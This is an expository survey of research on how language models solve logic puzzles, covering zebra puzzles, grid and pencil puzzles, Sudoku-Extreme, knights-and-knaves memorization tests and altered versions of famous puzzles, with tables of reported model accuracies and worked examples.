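Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, print a small example. Eric, Peter and Arnold live in houses 1 to 3, numbered from left to right. Their drinks are milk, water and tea, and their hobbies are photography, cooking and gardening. In slightly shortened form, the clues are:

1. Arnold is not in house 1.
2. Eric drinks milk.
3. The photographer is not in house 1.
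4. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold drinks water.
6. The milk drinker is not in house 2.

Three names can go into three houses in 6 ways, as can three drinks and three hobbies, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 candidates. The table shows how many candidates remain after each clue, with the clues applied in a convenient order.

| Clue | What follows | Candidates left |
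|---|---|---|
| 4 | The milk drinker has a neighbour on the left, so milk is in house 2 or 3 | 48 |
| 6 | Milk is in house 3, and the cook is in house 2 | 24 |
| 2 | Eric is in house 3 | 8 |
| 1 | Arnold is in house 2, which leaves house 1 for Peter | 4 |
| 5 | Arnold drinks water, which leaves tea for Peter | 2 |
| 3 | Eric is the photographer, which leaves gardening for Peter | 1 |

No step requires a guess. For a person, the difficulty is mostly finding a good order in which to use the clues, since clue 1 is of little use until Eric has been placed in a house.

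### Candidates and conflicts

For N houses and M attributes, the size of the search space is:

candidates = (N!)<sup>M</sup>

A zebra puzzle with three houses and three attributes has 216 candidate solutions. One with six houses and six attributes has about 1.4 × 10<sup>17</sup>, although its answer has 36 entries. The number of houses affects the number of candidates more than the number of attributes does. Two houses with six attributes have 64 candidates, while six houses with two attributes have 518,400, and both answers have 12 entries.

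This number does not depend on the clues, so it is an incomplete measure of difficulty. If the clues listed where everyone lives, even the largest puzzle would be trivial. Lin and colleagues therefore also ran Z3, a program for solving logical constraints, on every puzzle. When Z3 cannot deduce anything further, it makes an assumption, for example that Bob lives in house 2, and follows the consequences. If they contradict a clue, it backs up and tries something else. Each contradiction is called a conflict, and Lin and colleagues averaged the number of conflicts over 32 runs per puzzle. A puzzle with no conflicts usually needs only straightforward deduction.

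Zebra puzzles are NP-complete, which means that a solution is easy to check but no known method of finding one stays fast as the puzzles grow. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a chain of thought of polynomial length can solve only problems in P, so unless P equals NP, no such chain is long enough for every zebra puzzle. Lin and colleagues expect that the number of tokens a model needs may grow exponentially with puzzle size. But results about puzzles of unlimited size do not explain why a model fails on puzzles with five or six houses, which an ordinary solver handles easily.

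### Errors in the written deductions

Nouha Dziri, Ximing Lu and colleagues (2023) studied zebra puzzles in *Faith and Fate*, along with long multiplication and a problem solved by combining the solutions of smaller problems. They drew each solution as a graph, with arrows from each intermediate result to the results that depend on it. Accuracy fell towards zero as the graphs grew, even for GPT-4. After training on many examples, GPT-3 was nearly perfect on sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones. They concluded that the models match parts of a calculation to parts seen in training and do not necessarily have a general method.

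They also argued mathematically that the chance of a wrong answer approaches 100% exponentially as the number of steps grows. Like the Tower of Hanoi calculation, this argument assumes that a model cannot notice and repair a mistake, which is a poor description of reasoning models.

Tyagi, Parmar and colleagues (2024), in *Step-by-Step Reasoning to Solve Grid Puzzles*, studied where models' deductions go wrong. Their dataset, GridPuzzle, contains 274 puzzles from a public website. The smallest have three categories with four options each. In one, for example, the solver matches four shooting stars to dates and places. They asked five models to reason before answering and gave them no worked examples. GPT-4 did best, solving 14 puzzles (5.1%).

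The researchers split the chains into sentences and judged the premise and conclusion of each. They did this by hand for 150 chains to develop their categories, then had GPT-4o label all 1,370. On a sample of 20 chains, GPT-4o's labels agreed with the researchers' for about 86% of the steps.

Most steps contained no error. More than 46% of GPT-4's steps drew a correct conclusion from a correct premise, and many others only repeated a clue. The correct conclusions mostly came in the first half of a chain and the errors in the second half, as one would expect if models can read off the direct clues but have trouble combining them. The most common errors were drawing a wrong conclusion from a correct premise and failing to eliminate options correctly. Some errors also led to later ones. In one chain, a model wrongly identified the third performer in a show as the one with flashlights, and then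 applied a clue about the flashlights to the wrong person.

Tyagi and colleagues also scored each chain by comparing the matches it accepted or rejected with the correct solution. GPT-4 averaged 0.59 out of 1, which they present as a sign of partly correct reasoning that the final answers don't show. The score is less impressive than it looks because, with four options, a random rejection such as "Sam did not win in 2014" is true three times out of four, and a true statement earns credit whether or not the model had grounds for it.

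More elaborate prompts did not help GPT-4. On 60 of the smallest puzzles, it solved 12 when simply asked to reason. With each of five other methods, including making a plan first, correcting its own answer and writing a program, it solved between 9 and 13. Differences of one to three puzzles are well within chance.

In *Assessing Logical Puzzle Solving in Large Language Models*, Yinghao Li, Haorui Wang and Chao Zhang (2024) tested models including GPT-4 on Minesweeper, in which the player uses the numbers on open squares to work out which neighbouring squares hide mines. Demonstrations brought little improvement. The researchers concluded that the models had the basic abilities the game requires but could not combine them into a coherent series of deductions. A demonstration can show how to make one deduction, but the next board needs different deductions in a different order.

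### A thousand zebra puzzles

To see how accuracy changes with puzzle size, Lin and colleagues generated 1,000 zebra puzzles, 40 for each combination of two to six houses and two to six attributes. For each puzzle, a program filled in a random solution, listed all the clues that were true of it, and then removed clues as long as the solution stayed unique.

Each prompt contained one worked example, a puzzle with three houses and two attributes. The example solved the puzzle in a few sentences, going from clue to clue without guessing. It showed the models how to format their answers, but not how to make an assumption and later withdraw it, which many of the larger puzzles require. All the models received the example, so the results do not show how much it helped.

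The table gives the percentage of puzzles in which a model got every entry right, grouped by the number of candidates.

| Model | Under 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>3</sup> to 10<sup>6</sup> | 10<sup>6</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup> | Over 10<sup>10</sup> | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 | 78.7 |
| o1-mini | 87.5 | 76.8 | 39.0 | 12.0 | 59.7 |
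| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 32.6 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 31.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.8 |

The top three, all reasoning models, also got worse as the puzzles grew, but at much larger sizes than the others. Among ordinary models, larger ones did better only on small puzzles. The Llama model with 405 billion weights solved twice as many of the smallest puzzles as the one with 8 billion, but hardly any with more than a million candidates. Lin and colleagues call the decline in accuracy as puzzles grow the "curse of complexity". Most models struggled beyond about 10 million candidates or 20 conflicts.

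The comparison favours o1 slightly, because the researchers ran it three times and took the best result. When o1 failed a puzzle, its answer also seems to have been far from correct. It got 78.7% of all entries right, which is less than its share of fully solved puzzles. This is possible only because the large puzzles it failed have more entries, and a rough calculation suggests that it got about a quarter of the entries right in those puzzles. GPT-4o got about two fifths right in the puzzles it failed. Perhaps o1 sometimes returned no usable answer.

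The number of candidates alone does not predict how hard a puzzle is. The smallest GridPuzzle items have (4!)<sup>2</sup> = 576 candidates, which would put them in the easiest group here. GPT-4 solved a fifth of these items, while GPT-4o solved four fifths of the puzzles in the easiest group. The two results come from different models and prompts, but the clues also differ. GridPuzzle clues can involve arithmetic, such as one score being 7% lower than another, or leave a choice between two people.

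### Longer reasoning or more attempts

The reasoning models wrote far more. An early version of o1 averaged 5,346 tokens of reasoning that OpenAI did not show to users, compared with 544 visible tokens from GPT-4o. On puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, o1 wrote roughly 400 hidden tokens per conflict. Above 30 conflicts, the number of hidden tokens stopped growing, and Lin and colleagues suggest that the model had reached the limit of its capacity. The model may have been searching much as Z3 does, writing more when it hit more dead ends, but the correlation is only indirect evidence of this because nobody outside OpenAI could read the hidden text.

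The explanation that o1 showed was often unhelpful. For large puzzles, it included steps such as ruling out houses 1, 4 and 5 for Bob and then putting him in house 3, without mentioning house 2. The placement was correct, but the argument was incomplete. Lin and colleagues therefore doubt that other models would learn much from these explanations.

They also tried to improve GPT-4o with additional attempts and checks:

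| Method | All puzzles | Over 10<sup>10</sup> candidates |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 31.7% | 0.5% |
| A vote among 32 answers | 38.0% | 0.5% |
| A vote among 128 answers | 37.6% | 0.0% |
| Choice among 32 answers by a model trained to rate answers | 33.9% | 0.0% |
| One request to look for mistakes | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| Two such requests | 32.1% | 0.0% |
| A request that also reveals whether the answer is wrong | 34.8% | 0.5% |
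| At least one right answer among 128 | 69.1% | 7.0% |

The last row shows the highest accuracy that any method of choosing among the attempts could reach. GPT-4o evidently produced many right answers that voting missed. The 69.1% is achievable in practice because a short program can test an answer to a zebra puzzle against the clues, just as a program can check an expression in the Game of 24. Lin and colleagues treat this limit as theoretical on the grounds that reaching it requires knowing the solution. Even at 69.1% overall, most of the largest puzzles would remain unsolved.

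Self-checking raised GPT-4o's accuracy by one point, and a second round erased most of that gain. Even telling the model that its answer was wrong added only about three points, so it struggled more to find the right solution than to recognise an error.

Accuracy still falls as the number of candidates grows, but the decline comes at larger sizes for later models. In the group with 10<sup>6</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup> candidates, o1 solved 78% of puzzles, while OpenAI's later o3-mini solved 88% at its medium effort setting. *MultiZebraLogic* (Bruun and Smart, 2025) cites the o3-mini figure for comparison with its own, harder puzzles.

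### Irrelevant clues

Useless clues can also make a puzzle harder without adding any candidates. Kazemi and colleagues added distracting clues to the zebra puzzles in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, where o3-mini at its highest setting scored 67.5%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.5%, GPT-4o 32.0% and DeepSeek-R1 8.0%. Guessing would score 15.4%. R1 probably ran out of tokens, the usual cause of very low scores on this benchmark. These scores do not isolate the effect of the distracting clues, because the puzzles also differ from ZebraLogic's in other ways.

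Bruun and Smart measured the effect of irrelevant clues by generating puzzles with and without them. One such clue was that the handball player knows that snails are molluscs. Their main theme was Danish open sandwiches, with 100 puzzles of each size. Adding five irrelevant clues lowered o3-mini's accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points over all sizes, and adding one lowered it by 0.9. The loss was concentrated in the larger puzzles. It was 15 points for puzzles with four sandwiches and five attributes, but the standard error was 7, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. GPT-4o mini, an ordinary model, lost 1.9 points on average.

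With five irrelevant clues, o3-mini solved 42% of the puzzles with four sandwiches. Without those clues the score would still be only about 57%, compared with 88% on ZebraLogic, so the irrelevant clues do not fully explain the difference, although Bruun and Smart write that they can. Bruun and Smart also used more kinds of clue than Lin and colleagues, for example that one person does not live between two others, which may account for part of the remaining gap. The theme and the language made no significant difference. On puzzles of the same size about houses, o3-mini solved 40% in English and 33% in Danish, each with a standard error of 5 points.

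### Demonstrations that teach a translation

In the experiments so far, the language model did the deduction itself. In another approach, the model only translates the puzzle into a formal language, and a solver program finds the answer. The demonstrations therefore show the model how to translate rather than how to reason.

Adam Ishay, Zhun Yang and Joohyung Lee (2023) did this for logic grid puzzles in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Generate Answer Set Programs*. An answer set program lists the conditions a solution must meet, and a solver searches for everything that meets them. GPT-4 solved 92% of the puzzles this way. When it had to find the answers itself, it solved 21% without demonstrations and 7% with them. The demonstrations may have lowered the score by leading the model to answer at once when it would otherwise have reasoned first.

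Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-of-Thought*, extended the approach to Sudoku and similar puzzles. They used two sets of demonstrations. One set translates rules, with examples from other kinds of puzzle, and the other translates starting positions of the same kind. Here is the Sudoku rule that no number may appear twice in a row:

```
:- pos(X, Y1, N), pos(X, Y2, N), Y1 != Y2.
```

The term pos(X, Y, N) places the number N in row X and column Y, and the symbol at the start of the line forbids whatever follows it, so the line forbids the same number in two different columns of one row. Given this example, the model had to translate a rule of Hitori, a puzzle in which the solver blackens cells until no number repeats among the rest. It wrote the same line and added the condition that neither cell is black. The demonstration here supplied the notation that makes the rules and the starting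 position fit together, which the model could hardly have guessed.

Li and colleagues tested 200 puzzles of each kind. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini solved no Sudoku puzzles without the solver, but solved 99% and 100% with it. Translating all 200 puzzles with GPT-4o mini cost about 16 cents. The models without a solver had to answer directly because the researchers found it hard to design a chain-of-thought prompt for Sudoku, so the gap between 0% and 99% exaggerates the solver's advantage over written reasoning.

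Their Blocksworld questions offer a fairer comparison. When DeepSeek-V3 had to judge whether a series of moves was legal, it got 97% right with a chain of thought and 92.5% with the solver. When it had to recognise which goal a series of moves served, it got 62.5% with a chain of thought and 92% with the solver. A solver seems worth using mainly when the question involves a search, since a written chain of thought is good at checking moves in order.

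When the model used the solver, the few errors examined came from translating the starting position. In one Sudoku puzzle, the last row had 5 and 9 in the eighth and ninth columns, but the model wrote them into the seventh and eighth, so the solver worked on a different puzzle. The method replaces a long series of risky deductions with one short translation step, which can still fail, though a person can easily spot such an error. A high score mostly shows that the model can read and write the rules, since the solver does the search part of the reasoning.

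### Pencil puzzles with feedback

*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested models on a much wider range of grid puzzles. Its 300 puzzles, 15 each of 20 kinds, come from a Japanese website whose users share puzzles but consider it rude to post solutions, so contamination is unlikely to explain a correct answer. In one test, a model had to give its whole solution in a single response. In the other, it could make moves one at a time and check the board with a program that reported rule violations, such as a duplicate number in a row.

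The table gives results for GPT-5.2, a general OpenAI model whose reasoning effort users can set.

| Reasoning effort | Single response | Moves with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Low | 2.3% | 10.0% |
| Medium | 9.3% | 23.3% |
| High | 20.7% | 36.7% |
| Highest | 27.0% | 56.0% |

Every row uses the same weights, so the first column shows how much these puzzles depend on written reasoning. The two columns cover different puzzles because the test with feedback was so expensive that most models attempted only 30. On the 84 puzzles that GPT-5.2 attempted both with and without feedback at the highest setting, feedback raised its score from 20.2% to 56.0%.

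Waugh concludes that feedback can compensate for a lack of internal reasoning, citing Claude Opus 4.6, which without extended thinking solved none of 30 puzzles in a single response but 30% of them with feedback. But GPT-5.2 without reasoning did not improve with feedback, so feedback alone does not seem to be enough. Models can also write between moves, so Claude may have been reasoning in that text while a reliable checker caught its mistakes.

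The attempts with feedback took a median of 29 turns and a maximum of 1,221. Timeouts and other technical errors ended more than a quarter of GPT-5.2's attempts at the highest setting, so its score probably understates what it could do.

Waugh also found that the number of moves in a puzzle's solution explained about 9% of the variation in difficulty, while the solution's compressibility explained 39%. A puzzle with a long, regular solution is therefore often easier than one with a short, irregular solution. This fits the results on River Crossing, where the longest puzzles were not the hardest. On Sudoku, the best model solved only 5 of 15 puzzles.

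### Sudoku-Extreme

The most recent results come from Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard puzzles in which about 56 of the 81 cells are blank. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) tested leading language models on it twice, without demonstrations. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of 200 puzzles. In October, three newer models solved between 44% and 68% of 50 puzzles.

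The higher scores in October cannot be attributed to six months of progress alone. Davis and colleagues specify high reasoning effort and limits of 100,000 output tokens and one hour per puzzle for October, but give no such settings for April. The April models also scored zero on two other kinds of puzzle. One was snowflake Sudoku, a variant made of joined hexagons, on which the October models scored 96–100%, although with different puzzles. Since three strong models failed every puzzle of three kinds, the settings are probably part of the cause. The newer models may well be better too, but the two tests cannot separate these explanations.

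| Model, October 2026 | Sudoku-Extreme | Puzzles cut off | Average tokens per Sudoku | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68% | 6 of 50 | 28,336 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 14 of 50 | 50,794 | 26% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 11 of 50 | 18,797 | 12% |

Puzzles that were cut off count as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the token limit on 14 puzzles, and the two OpenAI models were cut off by errors at the service that ran them. Among the puzzles each model finished, GPT-6 Astra solved 77%, Claude Opus 5.5 75% and GPT-6.1 Sol 56%. These shares are somewhat too high, since the hardest puzzles probably take longest and are the most likely to hit a limit. With only 50 puzzles, the difference between the top two models could be due to chance. Most of the wrong grids broke a rule of Sudoku, so a simple check would have caught them.

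The mazes measure 30 by 30 squares, and the model has to redraw the whole grid with a shortest path of at least 110 steps. In 14 to 21 of the 50 mazes, depending on the model, the path was valid but too long. In another 16 to 18, the grid was malformed, almost always because a row had 29 characters instead of 30. About a third of the answers therefore failed because the model drew the grid incorrectly, which is weak evidence about whether it could find a path. The Sudoku scores are better evidence about reasoning, because a nine-digit row is easy to copy.

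Davis and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with 800 million weights, to answer Sudoku-Extreme puzzles directly, using 1,000 puzzles and their solutions with no steps in between. It solved none of 256 test puzzles. They also trained versions of the model on easier puzzles, made by blanking random cells in finished grids. A single attempt succeeded 98.6% of the time with one blank, 55.9% with 16 and 8.7% with 32. A model that answers directly must fill in the first blank cell before it has worked out the others.

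A network a thousandth of that size solved almost everything. The researchers' own system has about 800,000 weights and does not use language. For each cell, it keeps a list of the digits that are still possible, and it works in rounds:

1. The network crosses out digits that it considers impossible.
2. If several digits remain in some cells, the system picks one of those cells at random and fills in the network's best guess.
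3. If the network detects a contradiction, the system starts again from the original puzzle.

It runs 64 such attempts side by side. This is close to what Z3 does, except that the network learned its deductions from examples and can make mistakes. It trained on 1,000 puzzles, plus rotated, reflected or renumbered copies of them, for 13 minutes on a single chip. Within 10,000 rounds it solved 99.999% of the 422,786 test puzzles. Three separately trained copies of the network gave 4 wrong answers in 1.27 million attempts, and in the other failures the system gave no answer. A slightly larger version solved 99.8% of the mazes.

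This result depends on the network applying the same layers repeatedly, normally 16 times, before it crosses anything out. In versions that apply them only once, accuracy dropped from 99.9% to 48%, even though the search around the network was the same.

The specialist shows that solving hard Sudoku does not require a large network, so the failures of language models have more to do with how they search. Unlike a language model, however, it cannot read clues in English and needs training on each kind of puzzle. When Davis and colleagues adapted the system to ARC, where each puzzle has its own unstated rule, its accuracy levelled off at about 36%. The network could no longer tell reliably when a guess had led to a contradiction, and more search did not help.

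## Knights and knaves: deduction or recall of known puzzles

Contamination is a greater risk with famous puzzles than with newly generated ones, because solutions to the famous ones probably appear many times in a model's training text. To tell deduction from recall, researchers make a small change to a puzzle and check whether the model's answer changes with it.

Puzzles about knights and knaves suit this test because changing one word can change the answer. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which. Suppose A says "B is a knave" and B says "We are both knights". There are four candidates:

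| A | B | "B is a knave" | "We are both knights" | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Knight | False | True | No, A would be a lying knight |
| Knight | Knave | True | False | Yes |
| Knave | Knight | False | False | No, B would be a lying knight |
| Knave | Knave | True | False | No, A would be a truthful knave |

A solver can also solve the puzzle without the full table. If B were a knight, B's statement would make A a knight too, but then A's statement that B is a knave would be true, which is a contradiction. So B is a knave, which makes A's statement true and A a knight.

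In general, let K<sub>i</sub> mean that person i is a knight, and let S<sub>i</sub> be that person's statement. A solution has to make this formula true:

(K<sub>1</sub> ⇔ S<sub>1</sub>) ∧ (K<sub>2</sub> ⇔ S<sub>2</sub>) ∧ … ∧ (K<sub>N</sub> ⇔ S<sub>N</sub>)

A knights and knaves puzzle with N people has 2<sup>N</sup> candidate solutions. With eight people there are 256, only slightly more than the 216 of a zebra puzzle with three houses and three attributes.

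### A score for memorization

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, wrote a program that generates knights and knaves puzzles about two to eight people. It builds each statement from claims such as "Jacob is a knave", joined by words like "and", "or" and "if", and keeps only puzzles with exactly one solution.

The program can also change a puzzle's logic and its answer. In one puzzle, Oliver says that he is a knight and Jacob is a knave, and Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is. Oliver is therefore a knight and Jacob is a knave. If Oliver instead says that both are knights, then both are. The program can also change only the wording, such as by using rare names, reordering the statements or replacing knights and knaves with saints and sinners.

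The memorization score is the share of puzzles that a model solves in their original form but not after an alteration:

score = accuracy × (1 − consistency) = (solved − solved both before and after) / all puzzles

Consistency is the share of the solved puzzles that the model still solves after they are altered. The memorization score is the model's accuracy on the original puzzles multiplied by one minus its consistency. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles, and still solves 40 of those 90 after they are altered, its memorization score is 0.5. A low score alone doesn't show that a model is deducing the answers, since a model that solves no puzzles scores zero.

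A solver that has memorized nothing can also score high if it is unreliable, because it gets some puzzles right once and wrong the next time. If it solves each puzzle, altered or not, with probability p, its expected score is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. A score well above 0.25 is therefore good evidence of memorization, provided that the altered puzzles are no harder than the originals.

Xie and colleagues first tested 17 models without training them on the puzzles. OpenAI's o1 solved 86% of the puzzles with eight people. No other model solved more than 11% of those, or more than 70% of the puzzles with two people, where guessing would get 25%. Changing the prompt made little difference to the weaker models. Voting among 40 answers raised GPT-4o mini's score from 63% to 74% with two people, but only from 42% to 43% with three. One demonstration assumed that someone was a knight, reached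 a contradiction and backtracked, a step missing from the ZebraLogic demonstration. It did not significantly improve the scores of the small open models tested.

### Memorization and generalization together

Xie and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, usually on 1,000 puzzles of one size. GPT-4o mini learned to solve nearly all of its training puzzles. On the eight-person training puzzles, memorization scores reached about 0.5, twice what unreliability alone could produce. The models did better on puzzles with new names or a new order than on puzzles with changed statements. When knaves were defined as truth-tellers and knights as liars, the models solved almost none, perhaps because they ignored the new definition.

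But the same training made the models better at puzzles they had never seen. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles and their answers, with no reasoning steps, GPT-4o mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, whose solutions it can't have memorised. It had solved almost none before training, and guessing would solve 0.4%. Training on puzzles of one size also generally helped with other sizes.

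As training went on, the memorization score rose, yet the models lost a smaller share of their solved puzzles to alterations. Both can happen at once because the number of solved puzzles also rises. These invented figures for 100 training puzzles show how:

| Stage of training | Solved | Still solved after alteration | Share lost | Memorization score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20 | 4 | 80% | 0.16 |
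| Late | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0.50 |

The score triples, but the number of puzzles that the model can solve in either form rises from 4 to 50. The experiment doesn't show that memorization causes this improvement, since both may result from more training. The model recalls some puzzles and works out others. Xie and colleagues could partly predict which puzzles the fine-tuned Llama model would still solve after an alteration by using its internal activations. Their predictor scored 0.70 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

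The researchers ran two further tests for signs of deduction. In the first, Llama 3 8B improved on new puzzles even when every training answer gave at least one person the wrong role. Recalling those answers could not have helped, but the roles that were still correct may have. GPT-4o mini did not improve under the same conditions. In the second, a simple classifier separated true from false claims about who was a knight almost without error, using the fine-tuned Llama's internal numbers. This evidence is weakened because the researchers scored the classifier on the same 400 claims they had fitted it to, although it did worse on the model before fine-tuning.

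Later work trains models directly on making deductions. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a solver program to check each step that a small model wrote. Training rewarded steps that followed from the puzzle but not from the model's earlier steps alone, and penalized contradictions. The best result on knights and knaves was 93%.

### Famous puzzles with the difficulty removed

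In the classic river crossing, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across in a boat that holds only the farmer and one of them. Without the farmer present, the wolf would eat the goat and the goat would eat the cabbage. The solution takes seven crossings. If the farmer has only the goat, one crossing is enough, but a model that recalls the classic solution may still send the farmer back and forth. This version has an obvious answer, unlike the impossible crossings in the Apple study, and the change removes the puzzle's difficulty, which rewording a brainteaser does not. *Misguided Attention* (2025), a public collection of puzzles altered in this way, includes a trolley problem in which the five people in the runaway trolley's path are already dead.

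Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made trivial versions of 97 well-known puzzles with as few edits as possible. One original puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and the question is whether all of them can end up the same colour. They can't, and the proof uses remainders after dividing the numbers by 3. The trivial version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and all become maroon.

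| Model | Original puzzles | Trivial versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |

Even a correct answer can come from recall. On the trivial chameleon puzzle, o1 went through the classic argument about remainders, found that it no longer ruled anything out, and answered "yes". This does not show that the outcome is possible, since it could be impossible for other reasons, and o1 gave no series of meetings that would produce it. Human graders found material wrongly carried over from the original puzzle in 38 of o1's 97 solutions. In 22 of them, o1 reproduced nearly the whole original solution and gave a wrong answer.

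To test whether the models failed the trivial versions because of the familiar wording or because they could not solve them, Malek and colleagues moved 64 of them to a new setting with the same logic, for example by turning the chameleons into football fans. All nine models did better, by 5 to 19 percentage points. GPT-4o improved from 33% to 52% and o3 from 75% to 80%. This is the clearest evidence that familiar wording causes some of the failures. Familiar wording cannot cause all of them, because o1 solved only 59% in the new setting. Some of the improvement may also come from clearer wording, since language models wrote the first drafts of the new versions.

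### Phantom recall

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) named this error and tested for it with 149 altered versions of 25 famous puzzles. They wrote the alterations by hand, and each changes the correct answer. In one, a man needs exactly four litres of water and one of his jugs already holds four, so he doesn't have to pour anything. Leading models solved almost all of the originals. On the altered versions, o3 got 59.7% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%.

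Five small open models scored between 22.1% and 49.7%. The best, Qwen 2.5 7B, beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is surprising for a model of its size. People graded the commercial models and an automatic judge graded the open ones, so the scores may not be comparable.

To see where the reasoning failed, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues split 50 chains from the open models into steps, and judged the premise and conclusion of each:

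| Kind of step | Share of steps |
|---|---|
| Correct premise and valid conclusion | 46–51% |
| Invalid conclusion, from a correct or an incorrect premise | 25–35% |
| Restatement with no new conclusion | 17–19% |
| Correct conclusion from an incorrect premise | Under 6% |

The most common fault in a premise was too little evidence for the conclusion, followed by an assumption that the puzzle did not support. GPT-4o assigned the labels and agreed with human graders only 71% of the time, so small differences between categories mean little. The categories show that the chains contain many bad inferences, but not how many came from recalling the original puzzle. The hand count by Malek and colleagues measures that more directly.

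Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also wrote a prompt to prevent the error, instructing the model to read the puzzle twice, work in steps and check that the answer fitted the question. They banned memorised solutions, outside knowledge and unstated assumptions. The open models improved by 4.7 to 10.1 points, and Qwen reached 56.4%. The researchers had refined the prompt by adding rules for failures they saw on benchmark problems, so the gain on unrelated puzzles could be smaller. The ban on memorised solutions may also fail if a model cannot tell when it is using one.

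### Typing errors and careless readers

Some of the answers counted as errors look like sensible corrections. In one altered puzzle, three ants at the corners of a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction". The intended answer for the chance of a head-on collision is zero, since the ants all go the same way round. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4, which is right if each ant chooses its direction at random. One response made this interpretation explicit. An ant can't pick at random from one direction, so a person might well assume a typing error too.

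That defence fails for another puzzle in the set, in which a condemned man must choose between rooms. In the classic version, the lions in one room have not eaten for three years, so they are dead. In this set's version, it has been only three days, but the models still produced answers in which the lions would be dead or too weak to hurt him.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* that reasoning models often dismiss an unusual condition as a typing or translation error, even when it is plainly deliberate. One puzzle stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, and a model took that statement for a typo. Jang and colleagues then told Qwen3-32B that the text contained no such errors. Its accuracy on 34 altered competition problems rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%, depending on the wording of the hint, compared with 72.8% on the original problems.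 The margins of error were 6 to 8 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but suspicion of typos evidently explains only part of the failure.

People make similar mistakes. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with 100 people on 30 riddles and on 30 copies with the trick removed. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, because his horse is called Sunday. In the copy, he leaves on Monday.

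They also tested for contamination by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The second column shows how many of the original riddles each model completed almost exactly.

| Solver | Riddles recalled | Original riddles solved | Copies solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
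| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| People | Not tested | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The more closely a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the copy. People showed the opposite pattern, so the models' mistakes are not just the ones any reader would make. However, few participants seem to have known the riddles, and Fascendini and colleagues excluded the answers of those who did. The comparison therefore leaves out the people most likely to make the same mistakes as the models, those who know the original riddles by heart.

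Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also state that people do better than models on their altered puzzles, but they give no human scores, and such assumptions can be wrong. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better than humans* (2026) argues that an earlier comparison overestimated how well people understand simple statements, and that people and weaker models have trouble with the same questions.

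A second set of puzzles used by Jang and colleagues, 80 trivial variants of ten famous ones, gives a stronger reason to doubt the comparison with careless readers. With long reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B correctly accounted for the altered conditions early in its chain in 96% of attempts, as judged by another language model, but only 37% of its answers were right. A careless reader would miss the change, but the model usually registered it before returning to the familiar solution.

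### Longer reasoning and newer models

On those 80 variants, the same Qwen model solved 68% with its long reasoning switched off. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did better without it, at 73% compared with 53%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 66% either way. Malek and colleagues, by contrast, found that reasoning models generally did better than ordinary models on trivial puzzles. They compared different models, however, so the advantage may come from other improvements. Jang and colleagues' variants are based on only ten puzzles, so a few of those could account for much of the loss they found. A long chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to detect that a puzzle has changed, but also more chances to go back to solving the original.

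The models in the riddle experiment are newer, and Fascendini and colleagues report that none of them used extended reasoning. However, they left the Gemini models on default settings, under which Google's Pro models normally reason before answering. Reasoning may have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro solve 86% of the changed copies, but it does not fully explain that score, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons by default and solved only 47.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, so memorising a puzzle does not have to stop a model from solving a changed version.

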